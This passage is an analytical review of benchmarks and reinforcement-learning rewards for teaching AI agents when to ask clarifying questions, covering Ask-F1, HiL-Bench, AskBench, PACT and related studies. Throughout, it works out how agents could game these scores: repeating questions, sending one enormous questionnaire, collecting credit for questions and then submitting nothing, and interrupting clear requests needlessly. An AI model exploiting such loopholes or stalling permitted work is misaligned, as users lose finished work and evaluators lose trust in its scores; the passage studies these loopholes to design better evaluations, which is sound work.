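On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 have almost the same Ask-F1 but different weaknesses. More than half of GPT-5.4's questions were relevant, but it missed over three quarters of the gaps. GLM-5.1 found more than half of the gaps, but about four in five of its questions were useless. A developer would need to make GPT-5.4 ask more and GLM-5.1 choose its questions better, so Ask-F1 should be reported with precision and recall. A model's weakness can also differ between types of task. Gemini 3.1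 Pro averaged 6.6 questions on database tasks and only 2.7 on coding tasks, where its precision was higher and its recall much lower.

*CONTRA* (2026), which tests clarifying questions in code generation, shows the same split. GPT-5.5, simply prompted to ask, had 59.3% precision and 15.1% recall. ClarifyGPT, an existing method, had 13.6% precision and 37.4% recall when run on GPT-5-mini.

The online ranking for *HiL-Bench* doesn't show whether the newer leading models ask a few good questions or a great many.

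### What Ask-F1 leaves out

As written, the formula doesn't penalise repetition, so an agent that asks the same relevant question ten times is counted as asking ten relevant questions out of ten. This probably had little effect on the published results. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task at a precision of 35.6%, which gives 2.35 relevant questions, and its recall of 59.2% means it settled 2.36 gaps. The two figures also nearly match for the other three models with published question counts. Either these agents rarely repeated a successful question or the grading software already discounted repeats. *CONTRA* avoids the problem by crediting a question only if it covers a point that no earlier question covered.

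If repeated questions earn nothing, Ask-F1 simplifies to 2h / (n + k), where h is the number of gaps settled, n the number of questions and k the number of gaps. One more question then raises the expected score if its chance of settling a new gap is greater than half the current Ask-F1. An agent with an Ask-F1 of 75% gains from asking only if that chance is above 37.5%, while an agent at zero gains from any question that has some chance of settling a gap. This threshold depends on the agent's score so far, but not on how busy the user is or how much damage a wrong guess would do.

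Every gap also counts equally. This is reasonable within *HiL-Bench*, because annotators had to reject any gap that an agent could ignore and still produce something acceptable "after a minor polish". But ordinary tasks mix trivial gaps with serious ones. Suppose a task doesn't specify what colour a heading should be or which customer's records to delete, and a wrong deletion is 20 times as harmful as a wrong colour. An agent that asks only about the colour has a recall of 50%, but weighting each gap by its harm lowers that to 1/21, or about 5%.

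Even a rough division of a request's details into mandatory and optional would help measure whether an agent asks well. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) makes this division. For "Show inventory levels", it marks the site and date as mandatory and the product as optional, since the user may want all products.

Every question also counts the same, although a yes-or-no question takes seconds to answer and a request for a full specification could take an afternoon. Combined questions are a particular problem for scoring. The simulated user in *HiL-Bench* matches each message to at most one gap, so an agent that asks clearly about all four gaps in one message gets one answer and an Ask-F1 of 40%. Asking in four separate messages would earn 100%, though most people would prefer a single message.

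In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built AskBench from existing exam and reasoning questions. The benchmark lets an agent cover several missing points in one message. But if the Ask-F1 formula gave full credit for this, an agent could send one enormous questionnaire and keep a precision of 100%. A grader can avoid this by splitting each message into the separate points it raises, calculating precision on those points, and reporting the number of messages separately.

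An agent may also lose precision for asking about a real gap that the annotators didn't plant. This could happen to a careful agent on the coding tasks, which come from SWE-bench Pro, where auditors found many unstated requirements. The designers reduced this risk by checking that the planted answers are sufficient.

Ask-F1 ignores timing as well. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each ran 100 sessions of underspecified office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, with the first question coming on average 43% of the way in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A question halfway through may be well timed if the gap in the instructions has only just become visible, but if the agent has already based half the work on a guess, that work may be wasted.

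Finally, Ask-F1 scores only an agent's questions. An agent that asked four perfect questions and then submitted nothing would score 100%. Among the models in the table, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks but solved only 27% of them, while Claude solved 39%. The designers report pass rates beside Ask-F1 for this reason, and other benchmarks that use it should do the same.

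### What clean tasks add

Every task in *HiL-Bench* has gaps, so the benchmark cannot show how often an agent asks questions when the user has already given all the necessary information. Measuring that requires *clean tasks*, which have no gaps. An agent that begins every job with four questions might do well on the benchmark but frustrate users in an office where most requests are clear.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, mixed the two kinds of task. They turned shopping conversations into 2,483 test episodes. In each one, a customer refers to an item with a phrase such as "that jacket", and the agent sees a list of the items the customer could mean. The agent can name an item or ask about a property such as its brand or position in the shop. The list has several items in 782 episodes and only one in the other 1,701, where no question is needed.

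The first test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, without training it for the task. The prompt told it only that it was a shopping assistant and should respond to the user. It asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of those that needed one, so it was more likely to ask when the request was clear.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy also calculate an F1 score, but they count episodes rather than individual questions. Among episodes in which the agent asked a question, precision is the share that needed one. Recall is the share of ambiguous episodes in which the agent asked. The untrained model scored 0.218. If only the 782 ambiguous episodes were counted, the same behaviour would score 0.41, because no question would count as needless and precision would be 100%.

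The 51.9% needs a caveat because the researchers counted any reply that ended in a question mark as a question, and shopping assistants often end replies that way. In a separate set of 960 episodes, they counted 368 first replies as questions, but 234 of those were offers, such as adding an item to the cart, and only 6 asked which item the customer meant. The model was therefore mostly making sales offers rather than being too cautious. On ambiguous episodes, the same rule counted an offer to help with something else as asking, so the real share of those episodes in which the model didn't ask was probably well above 73.9%.

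They then gave the same untrained model other instructions. The reward in the last column is 1 for the right item and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 per question:

| Instruction | Asked when no question was needed | Silent when one was needed | F1 by episode | Right item | Questions per episode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 100% | 0 | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Respond to the customer | 51.9% | 73.9% | 0.218 | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 |
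| Always ask once | 100% | 0% | 0.479 | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.684 |
| Ask only if confidence is below 0.6 | 0% | 40.2% | 0.749 | 84.5% | 0.44 | 0.646 |

The agent that always asks would have a perfect F1 if the clean episodes were left out, but with them included it scores well below the agent that checks its confidence first. Yet the agent that always asks earns a higher reward, because it finds the right item more often and the penalty for each question is small. If the penalty were more than about 0.17 per question, the reward ranking would reverse. Neither score is wrong, but F1 has no explicit penalty for questions that a reader could see or change.

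Clean tasks are most useful when they closely resemble the tasks with gaps. In the shopping episodes, the single-item lists make it fairly obvious that no question is needed. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter design, in which each of 142 factual questions appears once in full and once without the name of the person or thing it concerns. For example, a question about the tribe Geronimo led becomes "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models answered 98.3% of the full questions and asked for clarification on 33.7% of the reduced ones, so needless questions were rare and the models' main fault was guessing. Of their attempted answers to the reduced questions, 52.0% were wrong, and only 5.7% stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

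The study also nearly reported the wrong result. Two people had graded the replies with high agreement (a kappa of 0.853), but both had marked most requests for clarification as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues found the mistake when they compared the labels with their own grading rules, and they changed 247 labels, 238 of them on reduced questions. Graders need a separate label for clarifying questions, because otherwise they may agree perfectly while penalising the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

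### Why a question should not score like "I don't know"

Researchers who study false answers face a similar problem. Most benchmarks give nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, and stating these values in the instructions. An agent whose answer is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p)L from guessing, which is above 0 only if:

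p > L / (1 + L)

The penalty therefore sets the confidence above which guessing raises the expected score. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.) An equivalent version gives 0 for a wrong answer and partial credit for "I don't know". With 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

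The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), reports a test of this scoring on four leading models of the time, using short factual questions. The models said "I don't know" more often when the instructions set a higher threshold. But with a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Telling an agent the penalty for an error evidently doesn't make its confidence accurate.

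A grader should wait to score a clarifying question until it sees the result of the agent's work, because the user still wants the work done after answering. "I don't know" ends the exchange, so a grader can score it immediately. Giving clarifying questions the same kind of fixed partial credit would reward evasion. If asking earned 0.75, an agent able to solve 60% of a set of clean tasks would average 0.6 by working and 0.75 by asking a pointless question on every task.

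Suppose a grader scores only the finished work, 1 if right and −L if wrong, and subtracts c for a question. Let p be the agent's chance of success without the answer and q its chance with it. By the earlier expected-value rule, asking beats guessing if:

(q − p)(1 + L) > c

The decision now depends on how much the answer would help. With L = 1 and c = 0.1, an agent with a 40% chance of success has an expected score of −0.2 if it guesses. If its doubt comes from an ambiguous instruction and an answer would raise the chance to 90%, asking raises the expected score to 0.7. If the programming is too hard and an answer would raise the chance only to 42%, asking lowers the expected score to −0.26, and the agent would do better to say that it cannot do the task, for a score of 0. A threshold based on confidence treats these cases identically, because the agent is 40% confident in both.

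Kalai and colleagues define an error using only the prompt and the response, so, as they acknowledge, their framework doesn't cover a user who asks about phones and means landlines. They mention asking questions as another way to signal uncertainty but don't work out how to score it.

### The numbers a fair report would give

No single score covers all of these faults, so a fair report would include several numbers:

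| Number | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Success on clean tasks, with and without the option to ask | Whether the agent hands back work it can do |
| Share of clean tasks in which it asks | Needless interruptions |
| Gap recall, separately for serious and minor gaps | Silent guessing, and whether it matters |
| Question precision by point raised, with repeats counted as misses | Needless, vague and repeated questions |
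| Messages to the user per task, and when they come | The burden on the user |
| Success on tasks with gaps: without questions, with questions and with full information | Whether the agent uses the answers well |
| Share of runs that end without a result | Stopping after the question |

AskBench also reports the share of conversations in which an agent asks another question after settling every gap, which is a useful check on when it stops asking. Its coverage figure is the share of final answers that the agent gave only after settling every gap. This figure leaves out conversations without a final answer, so an agent could raise it by finishing only the easy ones. The table therefore includes runs without a result.

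Results for clean tasks should be reported separately, because any combined score depends on what share of the tasks are clean. Suppose every task is either clean or has four gaps, and an agent asks exactly the right four questions on each task with gaps but two needless questions on each clean one. If Ask-F1 pools all the questions, the agent scores 100% on a benchmark with no clean tasks, 80% if half the tasks are clean, and 31% if nine in ten are.

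A benchmark also needs enough clean tasks to support a claim that an agent rarely interrupts. If an agent asks no questions on 100 clean tasks, its true rate of needless questions could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With only 20 tasks, it could be as high as 14%.

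## Training agents to ask without rewarding evasion

Developers can also use the scores given to an agent's questions to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes any behaviour that raises the reward more common. The model will therefore ask needlessly if the reward for questions is too high and guess if it is too low.

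### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Most training tasks for agents reward only the finished result. Suppose a task leaves open which of two date formats a file should use, and nobody is available to answer questions. An agent that guesses earns the reward half the time, while one that stops to ask never does. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lucky guess scores as well as a result the agent had made sure of.

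Ratings from people can have the same effect. A rater who compares an answer with a question usually can't see how the conversation would have continued after the question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy cite earlier research for the idea that, when people label a single reply, a question gets no credit for what the agent could do with the user's answer. In 2025, Zhang, Knox and Choi tried to correct this by simulating the later turns of a conversation before labelling the reply.

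Giving an agent access to a user is not enough to teach it to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial tables, with a simulated user it could consult. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous, such as a request for an amount that the table lists for two different years. When only the final answer earned a reward, the trained model asked for clarification on just 8.7% of the ambiguous questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model had asked no questions in the same test, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already tries occasionally.

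### A reward for every gap found

Trinh and colleagues reward the questions themselves:

reward = 0.3 × hits − 0.1 × misses + gaps found / gaps in the task

A question is a hit if it targets a gap the agent hasn't yet settled. Any other question is a miss, including a repeated question, so this rule closes the loophole that Ask-F1 leaves for repeats.

In a task with five gaps, a new hit earns 0.3 + 1/5 = 0.5 and a miss loses 0.1. A question with probability h of being a hit therefore raises the expected reward when 0.5h > 0.1(1 − h), or when h is above one in six. With three gaps, the threshold is about 14%. For a good agent, a question needs a higher chance of being a hit to raise Ask-F1, so the training reward encourages some speculative questions that would lower the benchmark score. Trinh and colleagues deliberately made hits worth more than misses so that the model would explore different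 questions.

An agent that asks about everything still earns less than one that asks nothing, which earns 0. Settling four of five gaps with 50 questions earns 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, while settling them with eight questions earns 1.6.

But the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent passes the task. An agent that finds all five gaps with five questions earns 2.5, the maximum, even if it then writes no code. Every training task also contains gaps, so the agent never trains on one where it should ask nothing. The formula could handle tasks without gaps unchanged, because it would subtract 0.1 for each question.

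The team trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks from one field, either coding or databases, and tested it on 30 other tasks from each field. Precision, recall and the pass rate all improved within the same field. Training on either field also led the model to ask better questions in the other, though these gains were smaller. The paper presents the gains in a chart without exact values. The tests were also small. With 30 tasks, a pass rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 48%.

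Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. A simpler explanation is that it learned to assume every task has several gaps, as tasks in both fields do. But its precision also improved, which suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because a model that merely asked more would have wasted more questions. Testing it on tasks with no gaps would help distinguish the two explanations, since a model that always assumes gaps would still ask questions.

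### AskBench and the penalty for answering early

Zhao and colleagues, who built AskBench, also trained models on questions with missing details. A judge model scores each turn of the conversation:

| What the model does | Before the last turn | On the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a final answer | −2.0 | 1.0 if right, −1.0 if wrong |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 | −2.0 |
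| Asks about all of them | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The last column penalises a model for stalling until the conversation ends. But before then, even a pointless question scores 1.2 points higher than an answer. As written, the rule also penalises a correct answer if turns remain, even when the model has already settled every gap.

All the training questions had missing details, so asking for clarification first was always safe. Fixing this would take more than adding questions with no missing details. The best response to those is to answer at once, but the rule would subtract 2.0 for doing so. The penalty would have to apply only while details are still missing.

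The training improved results on incomplete questions. Qwen2.5-7B went from 33.2% to 61.5% correct, and the share of answers it gave only after settling every gap rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. The untrained model got 49.1% correct when prompted to ask for missing information before answering. Training the model to imitate example conversations raised accuracy to only 42.5% and lowered its score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, from 0.526 to 0.247. Reinforcement learning raised the HealthBench score from 0.526 to 0.606.

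Some of these scores may be unreliable because the same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the tests. Zhao and colleagues trained a second version of the model to correct users' false claims, and it scored 99.2% on complete medical exam questions, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. That score is surprisingly high for such a small model, which may have learned to write answers that this judge accepts. The improvement on incomplete questions is better supported, because a different judge also rated the trained model well above the original.

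As expected from the rewards, training led the model to ask more needless questions on clear requests. On IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions, the original model answered every clear task directly, while the two trained versions did so on only 62.5% and 50%. These percentages fit a set of just eight clear tasks, so the drop amounts to three or four needless interruptions. The trained versions also asked questions on 94.1% and 100% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7% for the original.

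### Rewards that depend on whether a question was needed

If developers know which training tasks need a question, they can reward that decision directly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, did so for a simulated household robot that helps the same people over several days. The robot watches someone begin an activity and can either help at once or ask what they want. Its reward depends on c, the cost of a question:

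| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| Robot acts without asking | −1 | 1 |

If q is the chance that a question is needed and c is the penalty for asking, then asking scores q − c on average and acting scores 1 − 2q. Asking is better when q is above (1 + c)/3, which is about 37% when the penalty is 0.1.

This is much stricter than the value-of-information rule, which with the same stakes would favour asking when the risk of a mistake is above 5%. The two differ in how they score a needless question. The value-of-information rule counts the right help that the user still gets after answering, for a total of 1 − c, while PACT's reward gives the robot only −c. At a 20% risk of a mistake, PACT's reward therefore favours acting (0.6 against 0.1), although asking would serve the user better (0.9 against 0.6). This strictness protects people from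 constant interruptions, but it becomes dangerous when mistakes are serious. If a wrong action scored −L instead of −1, PACT's reward would favour asking when the risk is above (1 + c)/(2 + L), which is about 9% for L = 10.

He and colleagues also trained a version that receives a fixed penalty for every question and a larger one for every mistake made without asking. It minimizes its expected penalty by asking whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds the question penalty divided by the mistake penalty. This matches the value-of-information rule when the reply resolves the uncertainty. Both trained versions were highly accurate and asked fewer questions than a robot given a prompt with two examples. They often asked many questions at first and fewer later, once they had a record of the person's habits.

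Li and colleagues combine three rewards. The first is the accuracy of the final answer, measured by the words it shares with the correct one. The second rewards each question by how much the reply helps:

information reward = 0.3 × [log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)]

P is the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the right answer. The reward for each question cannot exceed 0.6 or fall below −0.15. It resembles the reward Deng and colleagues used for their clarifier, but measures progress towards the answer rather than towards the user's goal. A vague question earns little because the simulated user is instructed to push back and ask for something more specific.

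The third reward is a bonus of 0.3 for asking at least once when the request is ambiguous. The model loses 0.3 if it stays silent on an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one, and gets 0 for staying silent on a clear one. By itself, this bonus makes asking worthwhile when the chance of ambiguity is above one in three. Changing the bonus's size doesn't move that threshold, because the gains and losses scale together.

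The information reward can exceed the loss for a needless question, though. If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to 75%, the reward is 0.33, while the loss for asking about a clear request is 0.3. A model could therefore increase its total reward by getting the user to help with a question that is clear but difficult for it. Li and colleagues limit this by telling the simulated user that it doesn't know the answer and must never give numbers or computed values.

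Their tests with different combinations of rewards, on 1,952 questions about financial tables, are consistent with this calculation:

| Reward for | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

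The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking. Adding the information reward improved the answers but raised the rate of needless questions from 16.7% to 26.0%. Most requests are clear, so about 61% of the conversations in which the final model asked a question didn't need one.

The same method produced far fewer interruptions with another model. Gemma-2-9B asked on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, so about five in six conversations in which it asked needed a question. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of the difference between the models could be chance. The Qwen model asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two general-knowledge sets it had not trained on, and it answered about as accurately as before.

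Training can fail to teach an agent to ask if the simulated user replies poorly, because the agent then gains little from asking. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a model of only 3 billion parameters, the share of ambiguous requests on which the trained agent asked a question fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. In a check of eight cases, the smaller model's reply matched its intended meaning only once.

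### Credit only for a correct result

In a method from January 2026, questions earn nothing unless the final answer is right. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, use this rule:

reward = S × (1 + E × H) if the answer is right after at least one question, S if it is right without any, and 0 if it is wrong

S is a fixed amount, H is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how helpful the questions were, and E measures efficiency. With a limit of five questions, E falls from 1 for a single question to 0 for five.

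An agent that asks a good question and then stops earns nothing, which removes one form of evasion. But a correct answer after one helpful question can earn up to twice as much as the same answer without a question. With a helpfulness rating of 0.5, asking once raises the expected reward even if it lowers the chance of success from 90% to just above 60%. The model is rewarded for answering clear requests directly, as Chen and colleagues write, but it would earn more by first asking a question the judge finds helpful.

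Researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on vague requests with a simulated user. Its accuracy rose from 15.2% to 32.7% on mathematics problems, compared with 22.9% for the best alternative, and from 9.1% to 22.9% on programming tasks, compared with 19.7% for the best alternative. A version that answered its own questions reached 20.8% on the mathematics problems, so some of the gain came from the extra training rather than the user's information.

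Imitation alone lowered the model's score on those problems to 9.7%. In one example, the model asked for a missing equation, received it, and kept reasoning as if it were still missing. It had learned to ask questions but not to use the replies. A reward for the final answer can correct this.

On a separate set of questions with human labels for ambiguity, the fully trained model asked for clarification on 49.5% of the ambiguous questions and answered 70.5% of the clear ones directly. GPT-4o's figures were 15.4% and 95.6%. If failing to ask and asking unnecessarily count as equally bad, the trained model makes fewer mistakes than GPT-4o only when more than about 42% of requests are ambiguous.

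Chen and colleagues also tested their model with people. Participants preferred it to the original in 52.5% of comparisons and preferred the original in 19.6%. The eight participants were members of the research group. Every problem had a missing premise, so the test doesn't show how people would react to questions about clear requests.

### Several questions in a row

Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained agents on the shopping conversations and reward from their comparison of prompts. When each question reduces the reward by 0.1, asking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. About two-thirds of the training episodes are clean, and in those, asking can only lower the reward.

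They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate an oracle, a program that knows the right item and always asks about the property that best narrows the list. The trained model asked in every ambiguous test episode and in none of the clean ones, which can be recognized because their lists contain only one item. Its average reward was 0.938, compared with 0.486 for the untrained model.

Starting from this model, they compared three forms of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several attempts at each episode and reinforces everything in the attempts that do better than the group's average. ArCHer trains a second component to estimate the value of each turn. Their own method, BACE, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes both a question and an answer, and a small separately trained component chooses between them. The table gives the share of episodes in which each agent asked the right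 number of questions and then named the right item:

| Training | Two questions needed (184 episodes) | Three or more needed, or unsolvable (48 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| Imitation, then ArCHer | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| Imitation, then BACE | 85.3% | 56.2% |

GRPO and ArCHer made the agent worse at asking several questions in a row. In one of the five GRPO training runs, the agent stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 episodes. GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same credit, so it rewards or penalizes useful and redundant questions in the same conversation equally.

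The training data may also have contributed. Imitation learning included 18,600 artificial episodes that needed one to three questions, but reinforcement learning used only real episodes, fewer than one in ten of which needed more than one question. Agents were therefore seldom rewarded for asking more than one question and could easily lose the habit. Most of this damage is not visible in the overall rewards, since ArCHer still averaged 0.918.

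Imitation needs an oracle that knows the right decision at every step, and few real tasks have one. It also ignores the penalty for asking, so the agent would behave identically if each question reduced its reward by 0.5 instead of 0.1. BACE learns from the outcome and can adjust to the penalty, but its average reward of 0.940 was almost the same as imitation's.

### Combining the safeguards

Penalizing each question does little to prevent needless questions if every training task has a gap in its instructions. The first question then nearly always gains the agent more reward than the penalty removes, so the agent can learn to begin every job with one. Including tasks without gaps doesn't help either if questions carry no penalty, because an agent that asks a needless question and then finishes the work still receives the full reward.

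Even together, a small penalty per question and clean tasks only weakly discourage needless questions. Suppose half the tasks are clean and each question loses 0.1 points. An agent that asks one needless question on every clean task loses an average of only 0.05 points per task, while getting a single task wrong instead of right loses 2. Developers can penalize needless questions more heavily, as He et al. and Li et al. do, but the agent will then guess more often when it is unsure whether a question is needed.

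Rewarding an agent only for finished work prevents it from collecting credit for questions and then abandoning the job. But on long tasks, successes may be too rare to learn from. An agent that finds each of four gaps 40% of the time finds all four in 2.6% of runs. If it then completes the code in 70% of those, it passes about one run in 56. Rewarding the agent as soon as it finds each gap, as Trinh and colleagues do, gives it much more to learn from. A developer could start with these immediate rewards and later give them only when the agent passes the task.

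The gaps must also be ones that only the user can fill. Suppose an agent can find the right file by searching 80% of the time, but the user always knows where it is. If a right result scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and each question deducts 0.1, asking raises the agent's average score from 0.6 to 0.9, so it would learn to ask instead of searching. In *HiL-Bench*, the simulated user replies "irrelevant question" to such a request, so under this scoring the agent would lose 0.1 and gain nothing.

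| Study | Price for questions | Clean tasks in training | Reward for finished work | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | For misses | No | No | Long coding and database tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | For untargeted questions | No | Yes, alongside rewards for questions | Short conversations |
| He and colleagues | For every question | Yes | Only if the robot doesn't ask | Household help over several simulated days |
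| Li and colleagues | For asking about clear requests | Yes | Yes, alongside rewards for questions | Short conversations |
| Chen and colleagues | Smaller bonus for each extra question | No | Yes, and questions earn nothing without it | Mathematics, short programs and document editing |
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | For every question | Yes | Yes | Choosing an item from a list |

Only Khebour and Krishnaswamy combine all four safeguards, and they do so in a game with at most three questions and a list of every possible answer. Trinh and colleagues are the only ones to train on long coding tasks, where an agent may discover a gap after many steps, but they include no clean tasks and no reward for finishing. The household robot works over several days, but each decision is a short one about what to do next. None of these studies tests all four safeguards on long agent tasks, so we don't yet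 know whether training can teach a coding agent to ask about real gaps without also teaching it to interrupt when the instructions are clear.
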